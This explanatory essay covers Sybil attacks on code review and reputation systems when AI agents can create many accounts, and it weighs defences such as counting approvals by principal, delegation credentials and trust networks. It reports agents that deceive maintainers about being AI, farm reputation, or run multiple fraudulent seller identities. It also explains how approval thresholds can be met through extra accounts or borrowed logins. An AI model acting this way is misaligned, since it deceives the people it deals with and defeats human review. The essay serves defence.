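*Agent Bazaar* (2026) studied a single language-model agent that ran several seller identities in a simulated marketplace and worded their listings differently, even though the fraudulent offers were equivalent. An agent could presumably vary the style of its code reviews across accounts in the same way. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds a variant in which the attacker takes over other people's agents. Each account then has a different, genuine owner, so even a perfect count of owners would not reveal the attack.

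Some tests that used to separate people from software no longer do so reliably. Websites have long used CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, so that opening each new account takes a little human time. According to *Perceptual Gaps* (2026), models that handle both text and images now have little trouble with the traditional text and picture puzzles. Interactive puzzles have held up better. *HLL* (2026) tested eight leading agents on them. The agents' success varied sharply with the type of puzzle, fell on cluttered web pages, and fell further when they also had to produce a valid record of how they reached the answer. Those results date from June 2026 and may not last. Even a perfect CAPTCHA would show only that a human was briefly present, and one person can solve fifty of them for fifty accounts.

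A sample review is a worse test still. Agents already review code routinely, so fifty competent sample reviews are hardly evidence of fifty applicants.

### The exception for a central authority

Douceur allows one exception, a logically centralised authority that certifies identities. "Logically" means the authority can have many offices or servers, as long as they act as one when deciding who gets an identity. It can use information from outside the network, such as passports. In a software team, the authority is usually the employer or the maintainers who grant write permission.

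People may depend on an authority without realising it. One of Douceur's examples is a storage system that identified computers partly by their internet addresses, and so depended on the organisations that allocate those addresses. He warned that an apparently unrelated change can then undermine security. At the time, engineers were proposing privacy features for IPv6, the newer addressing system, and these would have removed much of the central control that the storage system relied on.

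Later researchers have not found a general substitute for a trusted authority. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* sorted 90 papers and found that about half either recommended certification or described the problem without solving it. To deter false identities, a blockchain would have to make running several identities more expensive for one participant than for several participants running one each. Kwon, Liu and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Impossibility of Full Decentralization in Permissionless Blockchains* that nobody yet knew how to do this without a trusted third party. Expelling an attacker is no easier than keeping one out, because a participant banned from an open network can return under a new identity, as Patel, Biswas and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Recent Advancements in Secure Peer-to-Peer Networks*.

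Douceur concludes that, without an authority, participants must have nearly equal resources and must all test every identity at the same time. If they accept vouching, they must also require more vouchers than there are dishonest participants. For a large system, he calls these conditions "neither justifiable as assumptions nor practically realizable as system requirements". Six maintainers can test every identity at once by meeting in one room, where nobody can pose as two people. The difficulty arises when a project wants to count approvals from people its maintainers will never meet.

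### Why Byzantine voting needs a membership list

Protocols with Byzantine fault tolerance keep a group of computers in agreement even if up to a fixed share of them send false messages, or different messages to different members. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) describes one of the best-known. These protocols might seem to offer a way round Douceur's result.

A typical protocol of this kind has n = 3f + 1 members, of whom up to f may be dishonest, and it acts once 2f + 1 agree. With four members, for example, one may be dishonest and three have to agree. Any two groups of 2f + 1 have at least f + 1 members in common, so at least one honest member belongs to both. Honest members don't support two conflicting decisions, so the protocol can't make both.

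These numbers apply only if each member appears on the list once. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2023), in *Permissionless Consensus*, call this the permissioned setting, in which the list is fixed when the protocol starts and each participant has one identifier. If the dishonest member of the group of four adds three more accounts, it holds four places out of seven, and a group of seven tolerates only two dishonest members. Gupta, Saia and Young, in *Bankrupting Sybil Despite Churn*, therefore treat keeping false identities in the minority as a condition for using Byzantine protocols.

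Douceur's rule of thumb is that if each attacker can present g identities, a system that tolerates a share φ of dishonest identities tolerates only a share φ/g of dishonest entities. In the project with 100 honest reviewers, an attacker with 50 accounts is one of 101 people but holds 50 of the 150 places, one more than the 49 dishonest members a Byzantine protocol of that size can tolerate.

Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden proved that no cleverer protocol would escape the problem. If participants can create identities freely, no protocol can guarantee agreement, however small the share of dishonest participants. This is true even if all messages arrive on time and everyone knows who the participants are, though not which identities belong to whom. The protocol has to meet two conditions: the honest members all reach the same decision, and if everybody starts with the same opinion, that opinion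 wins. Applied to a decision about merging a change, the proof compares three situations:

1. Everybody starts out against the merge. One dishonest member ignores this and simulates a second camp, as large as the honest one, that is in favour. The honest members must decide against.
2. Now the honest members are in favour, except for one, Ana, who is against. The dishonest member simulates everyone else needed to make up the same two camps. Ana sees exactly what she saw in the first situation, so she decides against, and the other honest members must agree with her.
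3. Everybody starts out in favour, but Ana is now dishonest and behaves as she did in the second situation. The honest members must decide in favour. Yet they see exactly what they saw in the second situation, where they decided against.

No protocol can give two different answers to the same messages. At most two members are ever dishonest, so a large enough group makes their share as small as one likes.

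The proof fails if each participant can have only one identity. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden cite an earlier result that agreement is then possible even when nobody knows in advance who the participants are. A Byzantine protocol can therefore work without a complete list of participants, but it still needs a way to limit each one to a single identity, which is the problem Douceur posed.

Blockchains weight votes by computing power or money instead of counting participants, so nobody gains by splitting their resources across fifty identities. A software project that copied this would have to give the most say over its code to whoever has the most computers or money, and neither is evidence that a second person has read the change.

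## Reviewers enrolled by an authority

A company doesn't need to weight votes by computing power or money, because it can act as the central authority that Douceur's result allows for. It decides who works there, issues every account and can meet its staff in person. Its managers might conclude they have no Sybil problem, since outsiders can't add reviewers and each employee has only the account the company issued.

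That conclusion depends on enrolment, in which an authority approves an identity to take part and gives it credentials, such as a password or cryptographic key. A company enrols people when it hires them, and an open-source project enrols a reviewer when a maintainer grants write permission.

The company starts from a strong position because it governs every agent in the system and can act on any of them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls this singular governance. Under federated governance, several organisations run agents under agreed rules and none controls the whole system. Open environments have no central governing authority. A company that lets contractors or suppliers bring their own agents has moved from singular to federated governance, perhaps without noticing.

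### The premises behind the company's claim

The claim holds only if the authority alone can enrol reviewers, no agent can trigger enrolment or use another reviewer's credentials, and each account maps to a known principal. Under these conditions, the company can look up who is behind every approval and disregard any that come from the author's side.

In practice, the authority usually consists of several people and systems. The personnel department creates a record for a new employee, a directory service uses it to create a login, and a repository administrator grants write permission. Anyone who can carry out the last two steps alone can enrol a reviewer. A team leader who adds a contractor's account also relies on the contractor's employer to know who will use it.

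A false name at this stage matters less than one might think. Someone whom a company hires under an invented name still gets one account, and that account adds one to the number of reviewers. The count goes wrong when the company enrols the same person twice, for example as an employee and again through a supplier. (The false name still makes it hard to hold the person responsible later, as in the xz Utils case.)

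Agents put more strain on the second premise. A company that uses many of them will probably let software create their accounts, since doing it by hand is tedious. An agent that can run that software, or get another program to run it, is part of the enrolment authority, even if nobody intended it. Borrowed credentials are harder to notice. An agent on Ana's computer can often use any service she is logged in to. If it approves Ben's change through her login, the record shows that Ben wrote the change and Ana approved it, even though Ana may never have seen it.

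The mapping from accounts to principals can fail even when everyone is honest. Billing shows how, because a platform that sells AI reviews has to charge someone for each one. By default, GitHub charges an automatic Copilot review to the author of the pull request and a manually requested one to whoever asked for it. If Copilot wrote the change, the charge goes to the human co-author. If another bot wrote it, the charge goes to the organisation because, as GitHub (2026) explains, the company has no licensed account to which it could attribute an automatic review of a bot's pull request.

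Naming "the organisation" as an agent's principal is enough for billing, but an organisation can't read a change or be dismissed for approving a bad one. The person who pays for an agent may also not be the one who instructs it. If forty engineers can instruct a shared agent, the principal for each approval is the engineer who prompted it, and the company can identify that engineer only if it kept a record.

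### Counting by principal

Suppose the company has such records. It can then count by principal: take the accounts whose approvals count, replace each with its principal, remove duplicates and leave out the author's principal. If A is the set of approving accounts, P(a) is the principal of account a, and p₀ is the author's principal, the result is

c = the number of members of {P(a) : a ∈ A} other than p₀.

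The project merges the change only if c is at least k.

For example, suppose Ana's agent writes a change, and two of Ana's other agents, Ben, and Ben's agent approve it. The four approving accounts have only two distinct principals, Ana and Ben. Ana is excluded because her agent wrote the change, so c = 1. A project with k = 1 can merge the change, but a project with k = 2 needs somebody else to approve it.

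Counting accounts would greatly understate the risk. At the illustrative miss rate of 20%, four independent reviewers would let through 0.16% of bad changes, while Ben alone would let through 20%. This comparison somewhat underrates the agents, since Ben's or Ana's might notice a bug that Ben missed. But a second approval is also supposed to stop somebody who wants a bad change to go in, and an agent that Ana controls can't be relied on to stop her.

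| Situation | Approving accounts | Principals behind them | Count without the author's principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of Ana's agents, Ben and Ben's agent approve | 4 | Ana, Ben | 1 |
| The same, but Ben has not approved in person | 3 | Ana, Ben | 1 |
| The same four approve, but Ben helped to instruct the agent that wrote the change | 4 | Ana, Ben | 0 |
| One company is the principal of every agent, and 50 agents approve | 50 | The company | 0 |

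In the second row, Ben's agent counts as Ben because he answers for it, even if he never looked at the change. Counting by principal therefore ensures that a different person is responsible for the approval, but not that this person read the change. A project that wants both must also require Ben's own approval, as SLSA does by requiring human reviewers.

In the third row, two people directed the work, so the project has to leave both out. It is easy to overlook someone who joins halfway through and gives the agent a few suggestions.

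In the last row, a company runs all its agents centrally and answers for them as a body. The agent that wrote the change and the fifty that approved it have the same principal, so the count is zero, and it would still be zero with five thousand approving agents. The company can raise the count only by adding a human reviewer, and only if it treats its employees as principals in their own right.

Whether it should do so depends on whom the rule is meant to stop. Treating Ana and Ben as separate principals makes sense if the threat is a dishonest employee, or an agent that has gone wrong in one employee's hands. A customer who worries that the company might slip something into the program should group both under the company, since it can instruct them both. No internal review then counts for that customer. Users of an open-source project are in the same position if all its maintainers work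 for one firm.

### What GitHub and SLSA count

GitHub already counts by principal in one case. Someone who asks Copilot to create a pull request can approve it, but GitHub doesn't count that approval towards the required number. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* gives the current version of this rule, which requires another reviewer to approve before the merge. Without the rule, Ana could ask Copilot to write a change and then approve it herself as if she were a second person, because GitHub would treat Copilot as the author.

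GitHub can enforce this because it runs the agent and knows who started it. GitHub's *Application card* says that Copilot's coding agent is listed as the author of its commits (saved sets of changes), with the human who started the task as co-author. Each commit also links to a log of the session. If Ana used another company's agent through an ordinary account, GitHub would have nothing connecting that account to hers. The rule covers only the person who asked for the pull request. A colleague who later steers Copilot through comments has also shaped the change, so a strict count of independent reviewers would exclude that colleague.

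Automated workflows raised the same problem earlier. These are scripts that GitHub runs when something happens in a repository, such as when someone opens a pull request. In January 2022, GitHub (2022) introduced a setting to stop workflows from approving pull requests, because a user could otherwise use a script to supply the required approval and then merge a change that no other user had reviewed. To avoid breaking existing scripts, GitHub initially allowed these approvals by default. It now blocks them by default in new organisations, although an owner can allow them. Older organisations may still have the permissive setting and would benefit from checking.

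By contrast, GitHub's more recent *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), published on 1 September, announced that administrators can let Copilot's approval count towards the number of approvals required. The feature is in public preview and off by default. It can be turned off at the enterprise, organisation or repository level, and a repository's administrators can limit it to certain files. Copilot's approval lapses if someone pushes new commits afterwards. Otherwise, it satisfies the rule just as a teammate's approval would.

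There is a reasonable case for this, because the organisation sets up the reviewer and Ana can't simply tell it to approve, which makes it a better check than a second agent of her own. It may be enough review for a spelling correction in a help page. But it doesn't add a second person. Since August 2026, Copilot can also automatically review pull requests it wrote. If a project counted those reviews with k = 1, Ana could ask Copilot for a change and merge it on Copilot's approval, with no one else involved.

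According to the documentation, Copilot does not review files that list a project's outside components, which matter a great deal for supply-chain security. When it reviews a pull request, it also reads the repository's instructions for reviewers from the branch that contains the proposed changes. This is convenient for testing new instructions, but it gives the pull request's author some influence over the reviewer. A project that turns on Copilot approvals should therefore require a human reviewer for both kinds of file, which the path setting makes possible.

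SLSA has become stricter about automated reviewers. An earlier draft defined a trusted robot as automation that an organisation authorises to "propose and/or approve changes". The current definition no longer mentions approval, which leaves that to humans. *Source integrity threats*, from an older version of the standard, already covered fabricated reviewers. It describes someone who proposes a change from one account and approves it from another, a "sock puppet".

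The rules give different answers for a change that Copilot has written at Ana's request and uploaded through its own account:

| Who approves | Counts towards GitHub's requirement? | Counts as one of SLSA's two trusted persons? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | No | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | Yes |
| Ben's agent, through its own account with write permission | Yes | No |
| An automated workflow | Only if the organisation allows it | No |
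| Copilot | Only if administrators turn it on | No |

With k = 1, GitHub requires Ben, while SLSA requires Ana and Ben, so both rules require one person besides Ana. With k = 2, the rules differ, because Ben and his agent together satisfy GitHub's rule, although a count by principal would still include only Ben.

### Agent identifiers and signed delegation

Counting by principal would be easier if every agent carried a reliable record of whom it acts for. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier, so that anyone dealing with that instance could look up information about it. Ana's three agents would have three identifiers even if they ran the same model.

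South and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, added a link to the user. Their design builds on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards behind many "log in with" buttons, and works roughly as follows:

1. Ana logs in with a service that already knows her, such as her employer's, and receives a signed statement of who she is.
2. The agent has a signed statement of its own, which identifies it.
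3. Ana issues a delegation, a signed statement that this agent may act for her within certain limits, for example that it may comment on pull requests in one repository until Friday.
4. The agent presents these credentials to the code platform, which checks the signatures and the limits before it lets the agent act.

A platform that received such delegations could count the principals itself. Three of Ana's agents would present three identifiers and three delegations, but the platform would treat them as one principal because all the delegations came from Ana. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on how organisations could use existing identity standards to identify agents, authorise them and track what they do.

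*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for settings with no central authority. It combines four kinds of evidence about an agent: a fingerprint of its model, a profile of its behaviour, a cryptographic identity, and a delegation that ties its actions to a responsible human for a limited time. The fingerprint and the profile are meant to catch someone who secretly swaps the model. They are little help in counting reviewers, because fifty copies of one agent have the same model and probably behave alike, so the count depends largely on the delegation.

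The cryptographic identity doesn't limit how many reviewers one person can create either. An agent's owner can generate the key without asking anyone, and Ramil and colleagues assume that attackers can register valid identities and copy models at negligible cost. The delegation is useful because the owner can't easily disown the agent after signing it. But the owner still logs in through existing systems, and if those systems have given one person five accounts, that person can validly sign as five principals.

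Ramil and colleagues argue that central registration works poorly for agents, because owners can copy and retire them at machine speed across platforms that don't trust one another. This argument is reasonable for open markets but much weaker within a company, where one employer can register every agent and already knows their owners.

Even a perfect delegation record shows only which key authorised the agent. GitHub's Copilot coding agent, for example, has signed all its commits since April 2026. According to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026), the signature confirms that the commit came from the agent and hasn't been tampered with since. That rules out a forger who writes a commit and puts Copilot's name on it, but not an agent that followed instructions a stranger had planted in a file, or someone who used Ana's unlocked computer to start the task in her name.

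### Requiring several signatures

A project can also require signatures from more than one key before it accepts a change. The best-known model is The Update Framework (TUF), a specification for delivering software updates safely. For each role in the process, such as approving a release, TUF lists the public keys that may sign and sets a threshold for how many of them must. With five keys and a threshold of three, a thief who steals two can't publish anything. Changing the list of keys also requires a threshold of signatures, so one insider can't add extra keys of their own.

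Gittuf applies similar ideas to repositories that use Git, the version control system underneath GitHub. SLSA mentions it as one way to manage the keys of the people and programs that work on a repository and enforce rules about who may change a branch. Anyone with a copy of the repository can check the signatures against the rules, so they don't have to trust the hosting platform or an administrator who can switch protections off.

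Signatures can also protect the packages that users download, which pull request rules don't cover. The xz Utils contributor prepared the malicious releases alone. If each release had also needed the original maintainer's signature, the maintainer would at least have had a reason to check the package against the repository, although he could have signed without looking.

However, the threshold is only a number of keys, so its strength depends on how the keys are spread among people. Suppose a project lists five keys and requires two signatures, and each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year (an invented figure). If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least two keys are stolen is about 0.1%. If all five are on one computer that has a 1% chance of being broken into that year, the chance is 1%, ten times as high, though the list of keys looks the same.

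One person with two keys has the same effect. If Ana signs with her own key and her agent signs with another, the two signatures meet a threshold of two without Ben. The project could group the keys by principal and count each group once, but it can't tell from the signatures which keys belong together, so it has to learn that at enrolment.

### The gap between accounts and principals on Moltbook

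Moltbook had about 88 agents for each human owner, a rare measurement of how far the number of agents can diverge from the number of people behind them. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the ratio comes from a database the site had left exposed. The database held records of about 17,000 owners and about 1.5 million tokens, each of which let its holder act as one agent. The site launched in late January 2026 and was already reporting about 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026).

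The number of agents per owner may have been far more uneven than the average suggests. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Gal Nagli of Wiz said he had told his own agent to register a million users. If the site's total included them, one person accounted for most of it, and the other owners averaged about 30 agents each. A project deciding whose approvals to count should care more about that one person than about the average, although with k = 2, an owner with two agents is already a problem.

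The figure of 17,000 isn't a reliable count of people either. It is a count of owner records, and someone with two email addresses could presumably have had two. Wiz also found that the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. While the database was exposed, anyone who found the tokens could have taken over any agent on the site, and the records would still have named the original owner. Moltbook fixed the fault within hours of Wiz's report.

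Someone without access to the owner records would have had a much harder time. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) looked for agents with a common operator by studying their public behaviour. It found 160 pairs of agents that were active at much the same times, 301 groups whose names differed only in a number at the end, and 4,300 cases of duplicated text, which made up 20,211 posts and comments. In the largest case, 136 differently named agents posted the same command to create a digital token a total of 2,411 times.

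These signs suggest common control, but none proves it. Many unconnected people might copy the same token command from one set of instructions, and agents with similar schedules will often be active at the same time. The researchers also counted 1,183 agents that replied to their own posts, but this isn't evidence of whether two accounts share an owner. This method would also miss agents that registered and never posted. The owner table linked agents to their owners directly, whether or not they had posted.

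Moltbook therefore had the records to count principals, at least roughly, but published the number of agents instead. A table of agents and their owners is more useful to a company, which has employed, paid and usually met the people listed, whereas for a public software project an owner is only another account that somebody opened.

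## Account cost and track record as tests of a reviewer

A project that can't find out who owns an account can still look at what the account has done. Years of accepted changes are hard to produce, and an impostor who wants five trusted accounts has to produce them five times. On this view, a reviewer deserves weight because the account took a lot of work to build, whoever is behind it. That holds only if the work of building the history outweighs what an attacker hopes to gain by sacrificing the account's reputation.

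### Why newcomers pay dues

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) uses game theory to study communities whose members can change their names for free. In each round of its model, members meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone can see the history of every name. After each round, a fraction α of the members leave and newcomers replace them.

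With permanent names, members can keep one another honest by cheating anyone who broke the rules in the previous round. A cheat gains 1 extra now but loses 2 in the next round. If new names are free, the cheat can escape this punishment by returning under a new one. Members could threaten to stop cooperating after any offence, but then one malicious member or one honest mistake would end cooperation for everyone.

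A more robust solution is to make newcomers pay dues. Veterans cheat newcomers some of the time, and newcomers have to put up with it until they have a history of their own. Anyone who cheats and then changes names has to pay again. In a large community where mistakes are rare, the dues are just high enough if veterans cheat newcomers with probability

q = 1 / ((1 − α)(2 − α)).

Here 1 − α is the chance that the cheater is still a member next round, and 2 − α is the average loss from having a newcomer's name in a round when veterans collect dues. If members stay for ten rounds on average, α is 0.1 and q is about 58%. The community then gets about 95% of what full cooperation would give it, and each member loses roughly half a unit over their whole membership.

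Veterans must be enough better off than newcomers that nobody wants to start again under a new identity. Honest newcomers are disadvantaged too, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does much better once the community is so large that somebody makes a mistake in nearly every round.

Newcomers to open source earn trust by doing minor tasks, sitting through slow reviews and waiting a long time for write permission. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that suggest how many people this affects. Pinto and colleagues found that casual contributors made up 49% of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but wrote less than 2% of the commits. When Steinmacher and colleagues surveyed people whose pull requests had failed, about 30% said the experience had discouraged them.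 Afroz and colleagues studied the effects of AI-generated contributions and found that projects merged one-time contributors' work 18% less often than the researchers would otherwise have expected. Earning trust seems to be getting harder for all newcomers because maintainers can't tell which of them are worth their time.

The theorem is less reassuring about fabricated reviewers than about ordinary bad behaviour. The members it models use one name at a time and want to escape a bad reputation, whereas someone who fabricates reviewers wants several good reputations at once. Dues still help, since that person has to pay them for each name. But the model sets dues to outweigh a gain of 1, and a backdoor in widely used software may be worth far more. In the xz Utils attack, somebody spent more than two years building a reputation and then used it up on a single attack.

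Charging an entry fee doesn't solve this. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which wealthy members mind losing a unit of money only a hundredth as much as poor members do. With α = 0.1, a fee would have to be about 111 units to stop the wealthy from cheating and rejoining, but a poor member can gain at most about 10 units from membership, so would never join. A project that charged for reviewer accounts would likewise lose its volunteers at a fee far too low to deter a well-funded attacker. Friedman and Resnick preferred to give each person a single pseudonym that they can't replace, but somebody has to check that nobody gets two.

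### What a false identity costs

Without dues, an identity costs little more than opening an account. Many platforms send a code to a phone number before they accept a new user. According to *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), researchers track the daily price of passing this check on more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives average prices for the year to July 2025: $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, called the costs "absolutely trivial", according to The Jerusalem Post.

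The true cost is higher because some attempts fail. When the Cambridge team tried to verify US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts succeeded with one large provider and over 90% with another. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, a 26-cent verification with a 21% success rate comes to about $1.24 per working account. Five false reviewers would cost about $6. These prices are for social networks, shops and similar services, so they are only a rough guide to code platforms. The accounts also come with no history.

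The University of Cambridge attributes the high prices of false accounts in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. Regulation can evidently make false accounts more expensive, but a project that accepts contributors from anywhere is protected only by the price in the cheapest country.

Some signs of reputation are also for sale. GitHub users can star a repository, and many developers treat star counts as a measure of quality. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) reports 6.0 million suspected fake stars in five and a half years of activity. The study looked for accounts that did almost nothing except give a star, and for groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same repositories at about the same time. After excluding repositories that had probably not sought fake stars, it counted 18,617 repositories and about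 301,000 accounts in apparent campaigns. At the peak in July 2024, these campaigns involved nearly 17% of all repositories that received at least 50 stars that month.

Some of the suspects may be innocent, but 90% of the repositories had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025, compared with 5% of a random sample. The fake stars also brought little benefit. A 1% increase in fake stars was associated with a 0.07% increase in real ones the following month, about a fifth of the effect of real stars, and after two months the association turned negative. Developers may look at more than the number of stars.

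Many of the accounts that acted in groups had been active for about as long as ordinary users who give stars, so an account's age is little help in judging a reviewer. But accounts in the campaigns rarely opened pull requests or joined discussions, which He and colleagues describe as considerably harder to fake. In 2024, therefore, a list of merged pull requests was still fairly good evidence that a competent person had spent time on the account.

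### A track record in two weeks

An account named Kai Gritun, run by an AI agent, appeared on GitHub on 1 February 2026. Within two weeks it had opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories, according to Apostol in *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection*. Maintainers merged several of its changes, including some in the well-known projects Nx and ESLint Plugin Unicorn, without knowing they came from an AI agent. The agent also took part in technical discussions and revised its work in response.

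The agent then emailed maintainers to offer paid services, citing its merged changes as proof of its competence. One recipient worked for the security firm Socket, which investigated. According to an article on longform.social, Socket calls the tactic "reputation farming", which means generating activity to look trustworthy. Socket found nothing malicious in the changes, and they had passed human review, so the agent had apparently earned its record by doing useful work.

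The account's merged changes still showed that it could produce acceptable code, because a correct bug fix is correct whoever wrote it. Such changes used to be indirect evidence that a person had spent their free time writing them and was unlikely to be doing the same under nine other names. The agent's record doesn't support that inference.

Rahman and colleagues interpret such judgements with signalling theory, which deals with how people infer qualities they can't observe from things they can. A track record deters an impostor only if

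s × c > G,

where s is the number of accounts the impostor needs, c is the cost of building a record for each, and G is the gain from abusing them. When c meant months of skilled labour, even a small s was expensive. An agent reduces c to the price of running it plus some waiting, and many accounts can wait at the same time. If a project responds by demanding more work, it raises c most for honest volunteers who write their own code, much as Friedman and Resnick's entry fee excludes the poor first.

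Someone who abuses a trusted account loses its reputation, which used to be a strong reason to behave. If an agent can build a new reputation in a few weeks, the threat of losing one does little to deter abuse.

Useful work could still be a good form of dues. In Friedman and Resnick's model, the least wasteful dues are those that benefit veterans, as merged bug fixes do. But maintainers have to read a change before they can benefit from it. At the ten minutes that GitHub's guide suggests for each pull request, Kai Gritun's 103 would take reviewers about 17 hours. If a project grants write permission after 20 merged changes, vetting one candidate takes more than three hours, and vetting ten fabricated candidates takes about 33. Maintainers need as much time per change as before, even though the attacker now needs fewer resources.

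Some projects may prefer to judge contributors by how they behave during the review itself. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people with code-review experience in 31 countries. When a newcomer submitted AI-written code, respondents valued visible participation in the current review more than the reputation on the newcomer's profile. They wanted someone who could explain the change, had tested it and would maintain it after it was merged. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) proposes small "proof-of-engagement" tests for newcomers to pass before maintainers spend time on their work. The tests should be easy for genuine newcomers and harder for anyone sending large volumes of changes they know little about.

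Such tests would probably filter out a lot of careless work, and they are less of a burden than months of waiting. They are less useful for counting people, because one agent could pass them from several accounts, as it could with sample reviews. The survey recorded what reviewers say they value, not whether their judgements are accurate. Kai Gritun answered questions and revised its code well enough to satisfy several maintainers.

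### Ratings without dues on ERC-8004

A public registry of AI agents shows what happens when almost nothing is required of reviewers. ERC-8004 is a standard for recording agents' identities and ratings on blockchains, shared databases that no single operator controls. It launched in January 2026 so that agents from different organisations could decide whether to trust one another. Anyone can rate an agent except its registered owner and operators. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

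They traced each reviewer's address back to the address that had first sent it money, and flagged reviewers who shared a source as Sybils. Then they removed those reviewers' ratings to see what was left.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings flagged | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
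| Rated agents with no valid rating left | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Across the three blockchains, about 28,400 of 34,500 rated agents had no valid rating left, so most of the agents' reputations had no independent basis.

A shared source of money doesn't prove that one person controls two addresses, since unrelated people may get their first funds from the same service. Some flagged reviewers are probably genuine. But the largest groups also gave similar scores to one agent after another and reused the same labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion. Even if the method wrongly flagged a substantial minority, the ratings on BNB Smart Chain and Base would still be unreliable.

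An owner can get around the ban on rating one's own agent by using another name, just as a developer can get around GitHub's ban on approving one's own pull request. Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting influence per principal instead of per address. A public registry doesn't have a company's staff records, so it would have to infer the principals from funding patterns or get them from someone who checks identities.

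They also recommend that ratings cost more when more is at stake. On the Base blockchain, the median agent had received about $0.70 in payments, 259 times the price of a rating that could push its average score past 90 out of 100. On each blockchain, between 98.7% and 100% of ratings came with no evidence that the reviewer had paid for or used the agent. A bare approval on a pull request likewise gives no evidence that the reviewer examined the code.

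### Weighting reviewers by seniority

Instead of excluding newcomers, a project could let everyone vote and give veterans more weight. *Deliberative Curation*, the proposal for agent-run knowledge bases, works out a version of this. Each reviewer has a weight between a minimum, w_min, and a maximum. The weight rises when the reviewer's votes agree with final decisions and the community accepts their contributions. New accounts start at the minimum, so someone who creates m of them adds at most about

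m × w_min

to any vote.

This limits what each new account can do, but not what they can do together. Suppose newcomers have a weight of 0.01 and veterans a weight of 1, so that a hundred newcomers count as much as one veteran. The last column uses the US price of a phone verification to roughly estimate the cost.

| New accounts | Combined weight | Veterans they can outvote | Cost at $0.26 each |
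|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0 (a tie with one) | $26 |
| 500 | 5 | 4 | $130 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9 | $260 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 99 | $2,600 |

A thousand newcomers outvote nine veterans, and few projects have nine veterans who review the same change. Lowering the minimum weight to 0.001 would reduce the combined weight of a thousand newcomers to 1, but an attacker could respond by creating ten thousand accounts. The project could cap the combined weight of all newcomers at, say, half a veteran's vote. That would protect the veterans, but fake accounts could still outvote the honest newcomers under the same cap.

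*Deliberative Curation* is stricter about formal reviews and bars newcomers from them entirely. If a project enforces this, a thousand new accounts have no influence on formal reviews until some of them gain standing. An attacker then has to build a record for each account, and the cost again depends on c. The protocol limits the weight of each account, but someone with ten established accounts can have ten times the maximum.

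Seniority weights are still useful for discounting reviewers with poor records. In simulations with 100 agents, some of them careless or malicious, 82.6% of the items accepted into the knowledge base were good under the full protocol, compared with 79.4% without the weights. The difference was larger when only a quarter of the agents were honest: 80.7% with the weights and 73.8% without. But the population was fixed, so attackers could not add accounts during a run. The results therefore provide little evidence about how well the weights work against someone who keeps creating new accounts.

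Under the stricter rule, an attacker's first accounts also need approval from established reviewers whom the attacker doesn't control. The number of false accounts that get through then depends on how readily those reviewers accept strangers.

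## Networks of trust between contributors

When an established reviewer accepts a stranger, the decision usually leaves a record, such as a merged change, a recommendation for write permission or a signature on the stranger's cryptographic key. A project can draw these records as a network, with each contributor as a point and each decision as a line between two points. An attacker can shape only part of this network. Anyone can open a thousand accounts and have them vouch for one another, but winning an honest person's trust takes more effort.

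Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues (2006) built a defence on this difference in *SybilGuard*. They use the term "attack edge" for a trust link between an honest participant and an identity that an attacker controls. Every path from the honest participants to the Sybil identities crosses an attack edge, however many identities the attacker creates. If a thousand Sybil accounts are connected to the honest participants by only three attack edges, cutting those three links separates them all from everyone else. Real social networks seldom have such narrow bottlenecks, so a bottleneck is a sign of Sybils.

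This works only if the links represent strong trust. Yu et al. had in mind colleagues or relatives who trust each other not to launch a Sybil attack, as opposed to the "friends" people make in online chat rooms.

### Defences based on random walks

Searching for bottlenecks directly would require a complete map of the network, and even with the map the computation is intractable for large networks. SybilGuard uses random routes instead:

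1. Each participant randomly pairs every incoming link with an outgoing one and keeps to that pairing. A route that reaches Ana from Ben might always continue to Carla.
2. Each participant sends a route of w steps through the network and registers a public key with the people along it.
3. An honest participant who wants to check a newcomer accepts them only if their two routes cross and the newcomer's key is registered at the crossing.

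Because the pairings are fixed, two routes that cross the same link in the same direction follow the same path from then on. All the Sybils' routes that enter over one attack edge therefore share a single path through the honest part of the network, and at most w Sybils can register along it.

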